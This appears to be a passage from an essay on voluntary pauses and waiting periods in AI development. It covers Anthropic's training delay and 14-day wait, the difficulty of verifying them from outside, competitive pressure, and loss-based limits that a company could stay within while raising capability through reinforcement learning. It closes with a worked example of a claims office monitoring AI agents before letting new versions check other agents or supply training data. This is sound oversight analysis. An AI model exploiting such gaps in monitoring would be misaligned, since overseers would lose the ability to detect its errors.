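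Another objection is that outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping its word. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original November date, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its security is good enough. The wait also exempts safety and security work, so the company decides what counts as that work and what counts as capabilities research. The same post concedes that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. This is decent evidence that a delay took place, but it doesn't show what the company did during that time.

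The main argument against any company pausing alone is competition. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic accepts that one company can pause immediately, but says this would mostly change who is in front. It also says a credible joint pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. The 14-day wait has a clear trigger and end, but the company still decides whether it has complied. The training delay is weaker because it ends when Anthropic is satisfied.

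A limit based on a measurement might avoid this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A company would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but says loss has drawbacks as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable at that stage.

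A wait also needs to be long enough for the checks people plan to do. In 14 days, the claims office would check about 93 randomly chosen claims. Suppose 5% of the agents' assessments normally contain an error, and a new version doubles this to 10%. If the office sets its alarm to go off falsely in about one wait in 20, it has only a 60% chance of noticing the change. Testing with planted errors is quicker, because the office can run thousands through an automated checker in a day, but it covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

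The office should therefore use evidence to decide when each wait ends. It could bar each new version from checking other agents' work, or supplying data to train the next version, until people have examined 400 randomly chosen claims that it handled. At the present rate this would take about two months. The office loses little by waiting because it has no rival that might overtake it, and claimants still have the version that people have already tested.
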